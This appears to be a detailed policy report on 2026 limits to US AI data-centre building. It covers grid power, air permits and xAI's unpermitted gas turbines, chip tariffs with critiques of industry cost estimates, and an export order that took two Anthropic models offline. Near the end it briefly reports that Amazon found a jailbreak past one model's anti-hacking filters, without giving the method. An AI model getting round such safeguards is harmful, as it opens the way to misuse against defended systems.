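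Some kinds of supply also take years to build regardless of price. According to Gayed, Google agreed in October 2026 to buy 890 MW of new output from existing nuclear plants, and their owner, Constellation, will invest more than $4.3 billion to provide it. That is about $4.8 billion per gigawatt, or a sixth of the cost of the hardware a gigawatt could run. But the first of the new output is due by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032.

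Power can be cheap and still delay a particular site by years. It is harder to show that power limited the total computing capacity American developers added in 2026. Chips were probably the tighter limit nationally, because advanced wafers and memory were in short supply that year. Power may well have been the tighter limit in Northern Virginia, and it could become the main limit elsewhere if chip production grows faster than the grid.

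Forecasts have not settled whether American power supply will keep up with demand from data centres. An early estimate had global data-centre demand growing by 130 GW by 2030 and American power supply growing by 30 GW. The 100 GW difference does not measure an American shortage, because many of those data centres will be in other countries. More recently, requests for grid connections in Texas nearly doubled in eight months, while utilities in PJM's region cut their demand forecasts. Requests and forecasts both reflect what developers might build. The 525 MW of new supply in PJM's auction is firmer evidence that new power plants are arriving slowly.

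China has been adding electricity much faster than the United States. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, and the United States generated about 4,400. Chinese output grew by roughly 600 terawatt-hours that year, enough to run nearly 70 one-gigawatt sites around the clock. American output grew by about 130, enough for 15. Other users took most of the increase in both countries, so these figures overstate what was available to AI developers. A shortage of chips also limits how much of the extra electricity Chinese developers can use.

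### Who gets connected sooner

Faster studies should help every developer in a region, but many of the new rules help large companies most. A company that can sign a 20-year power contract or build its own turbines has more ways to avoid the queue than a small one. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, Savalia (2026) expects that customers ready to vary their demand will get power faster. This favours companies that can move work between data centres. A small AI company can share in these advantages by renting from a large cloud provider, though it then depends on that provider for capacity.

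Developers that started early also have an advantage. FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting existing agreements, and the Texas rule on forced cuts spares customers that connected before 2026. Two companies with identical data centres can therefore face different terms if one applied a year earlier.

Political access probably matters more where an official chooses individual projects than where general rules apply. The Energy Department selects federal sites and decides which power plants must stay open, while connection rules usually depend on a project's size, readiness or flexibility. The White House has influenced the general rules too. In January 2026 it and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for the backstop purchase. They wanted utilities and other suppliers to pay for it if they served new data centres that had neither arranged their own supply nor agreed to power cuts. That would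 reward developers for accepting a government's terms, but every developer would face the same terms.

None of these measures lets a government withhold power from a developer for refusing unrelated conditions, such as conditions on releasing a model. Federal law forbids undue discrimination in interstate transmission, and FERC thought even PJM's plan for a whole class of new customers might be discriminatory. Informal pressure would be harder to rule out, because a study an official deliberately slowed would look much like one delayed for ordinary reasons. Cutting off power would also be a clumsy way to punish an AI laboratory that rents its computing. At Abilene, for example, it would hurt Crusoe and Oracle as well as OpenAI, and OpenAI could move some of its work to other sites.

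## Environmental permits and local approval for data centres

Developers that build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection still need air permits and site approval, mostly from state and local officials. Since 2025 the federal government has tried to speed up its own part of the process, which is small for a data centre on private land. The clearest case of a developer saving time is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), which did so because a state regulator decided that its gas turbines needed no permit.

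### Which approvals a project needs

| Approval | When a data centre needs it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | The project uses federal land, depends heavily on federal money or needs certain federal permits | The federal agency involved |
| Air permit | The site has generators or turbines that emit enough pollution | Usually a state or local agency |
| Water permits | The developer fills wetlands or streams, or discharges wastewater into them | The Army Corps of Engineers for filling, usually the state for wastewater |
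| Zoning and land use | Almost every private site | The city or county |

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions. It affects a data centre only if an agency must make such a decision about it, such as whether to lease the land. A company that builds on private land with its own money and avoids wetlands usually needs no federal review. When a review is required, a 2023 law gives the agency one year for a short study and two years for a full one, with extensions.

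The Clean Air Act matters more often, because most large data centres have at least backup generators. Each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards and issues permits under it once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved the plan. Under the main threshold, which the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI sets out, a plant in an area that meets the standards needs a major permit before construction starts if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The developer has to model the effect on local air and fit the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment. Smaller sources can get a minor permit, as Abilene's developers did for their first ten turbines. The rules are stricter where the air is already dirty, so the same turbines may be harder to permit in some counties than in others.

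### The July 2025 order

The executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new power and the infrastructure they depend on, including power lines, turbines and chip factories. A project qualifies if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Every data centre large enough to be covered therefore qualifies automatically, so the other tests matter mainly for suppliers.

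The order tries to save time in several ways:

- Agencies must look for categorical exclusions, which are types of action that normally need no detailed NEPA review, and create new ones for these projects.
- Agencies presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. A $2 billion loan guarantee for a $5 billion project would normally need no review.
- A federal permitting council can publish a schedule for a project and move it into an existing fast-track programme.
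- The EPA must help by changing its rules on air, water and contaminated land, and the Army must consider a standard water permit for such projects.
- The Interior, Energy and Defense departments must offer sites on federal land.

Other federal changes also ease permitting. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how broad a NEPA review must be. That July Congress passed a law that lets a project's sponsor halve the deadlines for a review by paying 125 percent of its expected cost. In September 2025 the EPA advised that, before it has an air permit, a company may build the parts of a plant that emit nothing. The Senate's November 2026 bill on energy projects would add to these changes if the House passes it.

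It is hard to find a data centre that opened sooner because of Trump's order. At Abilene's pace of sixteen months to a first running building, a project started on the day he signed it would not have opened until November 2026. The order can't override a county's zoning decision, and it leaves air permits with the states. It probably helps most on federal land, including the four sites the Energy Department chose, and with the transmission lines and pipelines that cross such land.

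### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its first large data centre, Colossus, in Memphis in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines mounted on trailers. County officials took the view that turbines staying less than a year needed no permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines, says xAI ran at least 35 there without one, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15. Opponents appealed, and an anonymous online timeline, *Wiki/Primary documents*, records that the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot by six votes to one that December.

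By then xAI had repeated the approach on a larger scale for Colossus 2. The data centre is in Memphis, but its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On 29 July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told MZX Tech, xAI's subsidiary, that turbines which stayed on their trailers and left within twelve months counted as "mobile sources" and needed no air permit. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

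The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists the capacity and arrival date of every turbine, so readers can follow the plant's growth.

| Date | Temporary turbines brought in | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 405 MW |
| 11 March 2026 | 27 | 576 MW |
| End of May 2026 | 58 | 1,461 MW |
| Mid-July 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW |

On 11 March 2026, after about seven months, the state issued a major air permit for 41 permanent turbines. Two-thirds of the temporary capacity arrived after that date. Supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines, so xAI kept adding trailers under the exemption. Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that xAI did not tell the state about these additions in advance, and that the regulator said it didn't have to.

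The exemption depends on what "mobile" means. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* says each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two lorry trailers. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, points to a federal definition under which a turbine that stays still while operating is stationary, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* says the EPA ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits before they run. Earthjustice is one of the NAACP's legal representatives, but the EPA's position was a problem for Mississippi's reading of the rules regardless of who reported it.

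The NAACP sued in April 2026, and local residents filed their own case in June. The NAACP alleges that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major permit. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons. Both figures are for potential emissions, and actual emissions may be lower. Nitrogen oxides form smog and can aggravate asthma. The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant, and an elementary school is about a mile away.

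Residents also complain about noise. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, wears earplugs to sleep. Taylor Logsdon, who also lives nearby, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake and that she doubts the family could afford to move (*The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*).

xAI replies that it relied on what the regulator told it. It also argued in court that the NAACP had no right to sue and that citizens' suits of this kind are unconstitutional. Outside court, the company says it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls and silencers and is replacing the trailers with a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant. Fourteen of the 69 temporary turbines have catalytic controls that, by the manufacturer's specifications, can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. The other 55 have simpler ones.

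The state sided with the company in the agreed order of 30 July 2026, declaring that the turbines had not violated Mississippi's permit rules. The order barred new turbines after 15 July and set a retirement date for each existing one, but let 13 of the cleaner turbines run past their twelve-month limit, three of them by five months. Environmental groups objected that the order allows another year of illegal pollution, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

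The Justice Department also took xAI's side. In June it asked the court to let it join and dismiss the case, citing national security and the Pentagon's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Judge Debra Brown let the government join but ruled in October that it could not end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government had already gone to an appeals court over its request to join. On 23 October it filed a new claim that the suit cannot proceed over its objection (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026).

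A week later Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that she accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but held that this position did not bind the court and that the turbines are not mobile sources. The ruling removes xAI's main defence but does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

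The company said eleven turbines had shut down by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). The state's schedule allows the remaining 58, with nearly 1,500 MW of capacity, to run into mid-December 2026. The last must stop by 14 July 2027, so all of them may have stopped before the court reaches a final judgment.

### How much time xAI gained

If xAI had waited for its major permit, it could not have started building the plant until 11 March 2026, more than seven months after the first turbines arrived. The 18 turbines on site in August 2025 could supply about 364 MW in local conditions, roughly enough for three of Abilene's buildings, including cooling. Gaffney reports that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule. Power was therefore probably the limiting factor, and the exemption probably let xAI bring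 computing capacity online sooner.

The seven-month figure is only an estimate. xAI appears to have applied for the permit at about the time the first turbines arrived, but it could have applied earlier. It might also have qualified for a quicker permit by using fewer turbines with better controls.

Abilene's 360 MW gas plant, for which the developers got minor permits first, took thirteen months to build, while xAI brought in its first 364 MW on trailers in four weeks. Most of this difference comes from the equipment, because towing in trailers is much faster than building a permanent plant. The four weeks also exclude xAI's site preparation. But xAI could use so many trailers so quickly only because Mississippi didn't require a permit for them.

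The possible penalties are small compared with the revenue the turbines could have supported. By 11 March 2026, they could have produced about 235 megawatt-years of electricity if each had run constantly from the day it arrived. Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so that electricity could have supported $2.3 billion to $2.8 billion in revenue.

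The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Over the same period, that comes to about $28 million if the whole plant counts as one violation, or $556 million if each turbine counts separately. A court could count more violations or impose much less than the maximum, and revenue overstates profit. Even so, a fine would probably not have made waiting the better choice. An order to switch off the turbines would have been a much greater threat, and the NAACP asked for one in May 2026, nine months after the first turbines arrived.

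xAI's speed has other causes as well. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX may now be the fastest data-centre builder in the world, and Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, count 3.6 GW under construction across several sites. One favourable letter from Mississippi can't explain all of that.

### Local opposition and moratoria

Local opponents did not stop the Southaven plant, partly because the decision belonged to a state board. The NAACP (2026) complained that the board held its permit meeting on an election day, nearly three hours from the people affected. Opponents have done better where local voters or councils decide. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that voters across the country "overwhelmingly rejected" data-centre projects and initiatives on 3 November 2026. Musk had just announced two more data centres in Southaven.

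The best-known national counts are from 2025 and measure different things. Heatmap Pro used press accounts, public records and company announcements to count at least 25 projects that developers cancelled that year after local opposition. Together they would have needed 4.7 GW, more than five times the server power running at Abilene in November 2026. Data Center Watch added up the announced value of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed, counting a two-month delay the same as a cancellation, and reached $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025.

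Both organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. Heatmap Pro sells developers information on local opposition, and Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a security firm with technology companies among its clients. Neither count measures how much computing capacity the country lost, because a developer may build the same data centre in another county. Some of the cancelled projects might also have failed for lack of power or money.

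A moratorium stops a local government from approving new data centres for a fixed period, often while it writes rules for them. The number of moratoria is a poor measure of their effect, because one in Northern Virginia could delay several companies at once, while one in a county where no developer wants to build delays nothing. A moratorium usually exempts projects that already have approval, so it can protect established data centres from new competitors nearby.

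### Which developers permits slow down

Permit requirements depend mostly on location. The same turbines could face a short review in Texas, a seven-month review in Mississippi, or stricter limits in a city with dirty air. Large developers can choose among these places, and they can afford cleaner turbines or the fee for a faster federal review. A small company with one possible site has fewer options. The July 2025 order adds to large developers' advantage because it excludes data centres of 100 MW or less.

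Willingness to take legal risk matters almost as much. A developer that waits for a permit is certain to lose months, while one that builds first may be fined years later. The air rules therefore slow cautious developers more than bold ones, much as export controls slow Chinese companies that comply more than those that evade them. xAI had the state regulator's written approval, so its case is not purely one of evasion. If the court finds that the turbines needed permits all along, Mississippi will have given one developer a head start of several months by misreading the law.

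The xAI case suggests that governments can do more than a little to advance a developer they favour. Government help worked there because xAI needed only power, and a single state agency could remove the obstacle. Permits would be a less reliable way for Washington to punish a developer that refused its conditions. The federal government could withhold public land or a loan, but it has little say over a data centre on private land with a state air permit. It could object to the state permit on environmental grounds, and a court would then ask whether those grounds were genuine.

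## Tariffs on chips and servers

The president largely decides tariffs, while states and counties decide most permits. On 14 January 2026, Trump put a 25 percent Section 232 duty on certain advanced chips, but American data centres have paid almost none of it. The administration is considering much broader tariffs, which would fall mainly on companies building in the United States.

### Which chips owe the duty

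The duty applies to computers and parts under three customs codes, but only if they contain a logic chip within one of two narrow ranges. The Federal Register annex defines the ranges by total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses for export controls, and by memory bandwidth. The first range is a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s, and the second is a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s.

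| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Within a range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 GB/s | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | About 56,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

These ranges have upper limits, unlike export thresholds, which cover every chip above them. B300s exceed those limits, so an importer owes nothing on them under this proclamation, whatever the chips are for. Customs guidance in the Cargo Systems Messaging Service confirms that the additional duty on products outside the ranges is zero.

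Chips within the ranges are exempt if they are for American data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses. A data centre qualifies only if it needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI, which is roughly what one of Abilene's eight buildings needs.

Smaller sites can often use another exemption, for startups. The annex takes its definition of a startup from securities law, which broadly covers companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. Probably few small data centres owe the duty, because they would have to belong to a larger company, buy H200s or MI325Xs, and use them for ordinary commercial work.

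### A charge on sales to China

The government also uses the duty to collect its share of sales to China of H200 chips, which pass through the United States for testing, as the law firm WSGR confirms. The White House fact sheet named the H200 and the MI325X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* says the duty falls on products not intended for use in the United States.

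Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback. This arrangement depends on a clause in the proclamation, published in the Federal Register, that rules out drawback, so the Treasury keeps the duty when the chips leave for China. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Chinese sales in the quarter to 25 October would have produced up to $600 million in duty, if it declared the chips at their sale price.

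### Why $143 billion of imports paid so little

Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid little or none of the duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent charge on all of them would have raised $35.8 billion.

American builders avoid the duty mainly because they have moved on to newer chips outside its narrow ranges. This probably matters much more than the data-centre exemption, which Hsiao credits. Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. If American companies had imported that many H200s in a quarter at $30,000 each, with no exemption, they would have owed about $170 million. A duty on every processing unit would have cost nearly $18 billion a quarter. Including AMD's chips would raise the smaller figure,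 but not enough to change the comparison.

The $143.2 billion also includes ordinary servers, and import values can rise without more machines arriving. Factories in Mexico assemble many servers for American buyers. In *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association of technology companies, found that the number of processing units from Mexico fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell by another 24 percent from a year earlier, yet the total value more than doubled.

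CCIA concludes that a tariff would be a poor response to a trade deficit caused by higher prices. That is a fair point about the deficit, but much of the price increase must reflect better machines, because a server with eight AI chips does far more computing than an ordinary server from 2019.

### The planned second phase

The January duty was the first phase of the Commerce Department's plan. The department recommended a broader tariff at a "significant" rate once trade negotiations had finished, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. The proclamation also told the Commerce Secretary to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. In late August, Stan (2026) found in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the government had not published this review, which left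 companies to plan new sites without knowing whether the exemption would last.

The clearest account of the second phase comes from unnamed people who spoke to Politico that month. According to Tom's Hardware, the new tariff would apply to laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers, and Commerce officials had indicated that the January exemptions might not carry over. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to let each company import chips duty-free up to a limit based on the production it had committed to in the United States. Officials were also discussing phasing in the tariff.

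If a company committed to making a million chips a year in the United States and imported 1.5 million, it would pay the duty on 500,000. A 25 percent rate would then average about 8 percent across its imports. If it imported only a million, it would pay no duty.

Lutnick confirmed the general idea on 2 September. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports him saying that companies producing in the United States would not pay, while those that do not build there should expect tariffs. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes an exemption for companies that "commit" to American manufacturing. Under that wording, a company could get relief years before it made a chip, because factories take years to build. The government would then need a way to recover the duty if the company broke its commitment.

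A similar exemption already exists for polysilicon, the raw material for chips and solar cells. Duties on polysilicon products began on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), a company can avoid them if the Commerce Department has accepted its plan to move production to the United States, but only for the products and quantities in the plan. A chip tariff with the same exemption would let officials decide whether each company pays.

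AI developers would not necessarily benefit from a duty-free quota granted to chipmakers for building in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic do not manufacture chips, and neither does Nvidia, which pays TSMC to make them. If TSMC earned a quota by building in Arizona, the rules would have to specify whether Nvidia's customers could use it. By early December 2026, Trump had not announced a second phase of the tariffs.

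### Section 301 and excess capacity

The administration could also impose tariffs on servers under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) respond to foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. In March, USTR opened investigations into whether policies in 16 economies, including Taiwan and Mexico, had created excess manufacturing capacity (USTR 2026). On 25 November, it ruled against 14 of the 16.

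It proposed maximum rates of 15 percent for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, 18 percent for Malaysia and Thailand, 20 percent for China and 35 percent for Vietnam. Mexico has no ruling yet. Newsroom America reports that written comments close on 5 January 2027 and hearings open on 25 January, so none of these tariffs is in force. Each proposal has an annex of exempt goods, which will largely determine whether the tariffs apply to AI servers.

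Tariffs on Taiwan matter most for AI. The United States imported $86 billion of servers from there in 2025, so a 15 percent duty on the same amount would cost almost $13 billion a year. CCIA objects that tariffs against excess capacity make no sense for AI hardware, which is in short supply. The objection is persuasive for advanced chips, although a country with too little AI server capacity can still have too much capacity in steel or cars.

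China called overcapacity "a false issue", according to *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026). American industry groups support the proposed tariffs, according to a USTR statement reported in *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (EconoTimes, 2026). *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026) argues that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve global excess capacity.

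### CCIA's estimate of $180 billion a year

CCIA has published the most widely quoted estimate of what these tariffs could cost. It assumes a 25 percent duty on chips and servers with no exemption for data centres. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), the June version, sets out the calculation:

effective tax = equipment share × import share × duty = 78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

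Duty would apply to 62.4 percent of construction spending (15.6 divided by 25). The rest pays for land, buildings, power equipment, and hardware made in the United States.

The estimate's figure for hardware's share of the cost is sound. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply a total cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of server power. Its figure for the hardware in a typical site is $30 billion, or 79 percent of that. The import share is less certain. CCIA used the middle of a World Trade Organization range of 70 to 90 percent, but the ends of that range give an effective tax of 13.7 and 17.6 percent, which is not a large difference.

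The number of projects this tax would stop is much harder to estimate. CCIA divided the industry into three groups and assumed how much of its planned investment each group would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond the study period.

| Type of builder | Share of planned investment | Assumed loss | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% |
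| Debt-financed developers, such as Crusoe and CoreWeave | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| All builders | 100% | | 20% |

The debt-financed developers account for three-fifths of the loss. If they cut their plans by 20 percent instead of 40, the overall loss would fall from 20 to 14 percent, and the October estimate would fall from $180 billion to $126 billion a year.

CCIA justifies the 40 percent by arguing that a 15.6 percent cost increase would use up nearly all of the return that shareholders expect, commonly 11 to 19 percent. But this compares a one-off cost with an annual return. A project that costs $100 million and earns $15 million a year returns 15 percent, and it would still return 13 percent if it cost $115.6 million. Debt makes the drop larger for shareholders, so some projects would certainly fail, but the comparison doesn't support 40 percent or any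 other particular number.

CCIA cites the cancelled 600 MW expansion at Abilene as evidence that financial strain can stop a large project. This evidence is also weak, because OpenAI moved the capacity elsewhere.

CCIA's milder scenarios do not fit its argument either. If projects failed only once costs passed a critical level, a small tax should do proportionally less damage than a large one. But in the June version, a 1.9 percent tax, about an eighth of the full rate, causes losses of $16 billion a year, more than a sixth of the $90 billion lost under the full tax.

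The estimate doubled between June and October because CCIA used a larger forecast of investment and a later five-year period.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2026–2030 | 2027–2031 |
| Effective tax | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Planned investment | $2.25 trillion | About $4.5 trillion, if the share lost is still 20% |
| Investment at risk | $450 billion | $900 billion |
| Yearly loss | $90 billion | $180 billion |
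| Jobs at risk | 243,000 | 474,000 |

There was more planned investment for the tariff to affect, but the harm per dollar invested had not increased. Some of that investment may never happen, with or without a tariff.

The yearly loss also overstates the effect on the American economy. CCIA treats each dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost output. It counts 65 cents of that dollar as American value, including Nvidia's profit on imported chips, and then multiplies by 1.7 for knock-on spending. But Nvidia earns the same profit if the data centre moves to Canada. A project that is delayed from 2031 to 2032 counts as a complete loss, although the country still gets it. On the June figures, the projects that went ahead would also pay about $56 billion a year in duty, which the Treasury could spend or use to cut other taxes.

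CCIA also assumes that buyers would bear the whole duty. Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent in fiscal 2025, so it could afford to cut prices for American customers, but it would have little reason to do so while buyers elsewhere were willing to pay full price.

CCIA's members would pay these tariffs, as Stan points out. The association wants the government to keep the data-centre exemption, drop the 100 MW limit and extend the exemption to Section 301 tariffs. Nearly all of the debatable choices in its estimate raise the result, though its interest in the outcome does not make the arithmetic wrong.

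### Other estimates

ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimates that a 25 percent tariff on all imports of finished chips would reduce GDP growth by 0.19 percent in the first year, or about $60 billion in an economy of $31.4 trillion. The cumulative loss would reach $1.6 trillion over ten years.

ITIF's estimate is not a direct check on CCIA's figure, because ITIF included chips for every use and CCIA included servers. ITIF's model also seems to capture little of the AI boom. It predicts that purchases of information and communications products would fall by 26 percent, or $12.5 billion, which implies total purchases of $48 billion, a third of the value of the processing units imported in six months of 2026. ITIF receives funding from technology companies too, so it is not entirely independent.

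CSIS, which has less at stake than CCIA, published *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* in 2025, after Trump proposed a 100 percent chip tariff. It estimated that the tariffs then in force or proposed would add $75 billion to $100 billion to the cost of AI infrastructure over five years, equivalent to 15 to 20 fewer large data centres. That is $15 billion to $20 billion a year, far below the $70 billion of duty, before cancellations, in CCIA's June calculation. Investment plans have grown since the CSIS estimate, which must explain part of the difference. A later CSIS brief, *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, also considers tariffs on metals, which CCIA leaves out.

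All three organisations expect broad tariffs to make American data centres more expensive. The amount of construction the tariffs would prevent is largely guesswork, because nobody has observed how builders respond to a tariff of this size.

### The case for making chips at home

The government justifies the tariffs on security grounds. According to the Federal Register text, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but relies heavily on foreign factories. Its weapons, power grid and hospitals would suffer if imports stopped. CCIA itself says that Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Neither CCIA's nor ITIF's estimate of the tariffs' cost includes the value of reducing the risk of a supply cutoff, which is the policy's main intended benefit.

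A tariff could make American production worthwhile. CCIA reports that TSMC's costs are 50 percent higher in Arizona than in Taiwan. At Nvidia's 75 percent margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs $10,000 to make. Making it in the United States would add $5,000 if every cost rose by half. A 25 percent duty on the sale price would add $10,000, so American production would be cheaper. But if the importer declared only the $10,000 manufacturing cost, the duty would be $2,500 and importing would still be cheaper. The rules for valuing imports could therefore matter as much as the tariff rate.

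In the near term, the United States lacks the capacity to replace imported chips. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) notes that most of the announced American factories are years from opening, so companies would keep importing and pay more. Most advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory also come from Asia. A tariff that starts before the factories are ready effectively taxes data centres for several years.

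The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) celebrates the start of work on TSMC's expansion in Arizona. Trump attended a ceremony for it in early December. Tariff threats may well have encouraged TSMC to expand, but they can't explain the whole investment, because the company announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and later won federal subsidies.

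The data-centre exemption also works against domestic production, because an American cloud company that can import chips duty-free has no tariff reason to prefer chips made in Arizona. Until American factories can supply enough chips, it is hard for the government to protect data-centre builders from higher costs and also use their purchases to support those factories. Lutnick's quota is an attempt to compromise between these two aims.

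### Who a tariff slows down

The current duty holds back almost no buyers. It adds at most $6,750 to the reported offer price of an H200 sold to China, where US licensing and Beijing's import limits restrict buyers far more.

A broad tariff would mainly slow companies that build in the United States and are short of money. A large cloud company waiting for power would pay more for its servers but would not necessarily open its data centers later. A developer that relies on loans might have to build less. CCIA's three groups reflect this difference, even if its percentages are uncertain.

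If the government kept the exemption with its 100 MW minimum, smaller sites would be at a disadvantage. A 50 MW data centre needs about $1.5 billion of hardware. If 80 percent of that were imported, its owner would pay $300 million in duty, while a 150 MW competitor would pay nothing. An established company could avoid the duty by building one large site instead of several small ones, or by renting computing power from a cloud company that qualifies. Either choice would shift business towards the largest data centres.

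Chinese developers building data centres in China would not pay the duty, and they could benefit slightly if American companies bought fewer of the components that both countries need. A tariff on equipment for American data centres would therefore tend to narrow the American lead, which export bans are meant to protect.

The two measures also differ in strength. The table shows the estimated delay for a developer with a fixed budget that would otherwise double its capacity every seven months, the recent pace for the world's largest site. The estimates assume that hardware makes up 78 percent of the cost.

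| Situation | Increase in the cost of a site | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| American builder, 25% duty on imported chips and servers | 15.6% | 1.5 months |
| Chinese builder, smuggled hardware at 1.5 times the normal price | 39% | 3.3 months |
| Chinese builder, smuggled hardware at twice the normal price | 78% | 5.8 months |

An export ban works much like a tariff of 50 to 100 percent for a company that evades it, except that the company also risks losing the shipment. If a company obeys the ban, its delay depends on how soon it can find a substitute. A developer facing a tariff can always pay it, and a rich one may avoid any delay by increasing its budget.

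American companies can also build abroad. CCIA names Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf as likely alternatives, and many of these companies already have data centres there. A developer that built there would keep its computing power and avoid the duty, but the United States would lose the construction work and some control over the site. In November, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build AI data centres abroad, which could make this option less attractive. If he imposed that tax along with a broad chip tariff, American developers would face an extra charge wherever they built, while their Chinese competitors would pay neither.

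## Government orders aimed at a single developer

Export controls can target a single company, whereas tariffs apply to every importer of a product unless officials exempt it. In June 2026 the US government used an export control against Anthropic, an American company, which withdrew its two newest models from all its customers the same night. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after agreeing to cooperate more closely with the government. A government can therefore stop a domestic developer from selling a finished model within hours, without restricting its access to chips or electricity.

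### How Anthropic's models went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for testing such models before release. Several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

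Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way past some of Fable 5's filters (a "jailbreak"). On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring it to have a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreign people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

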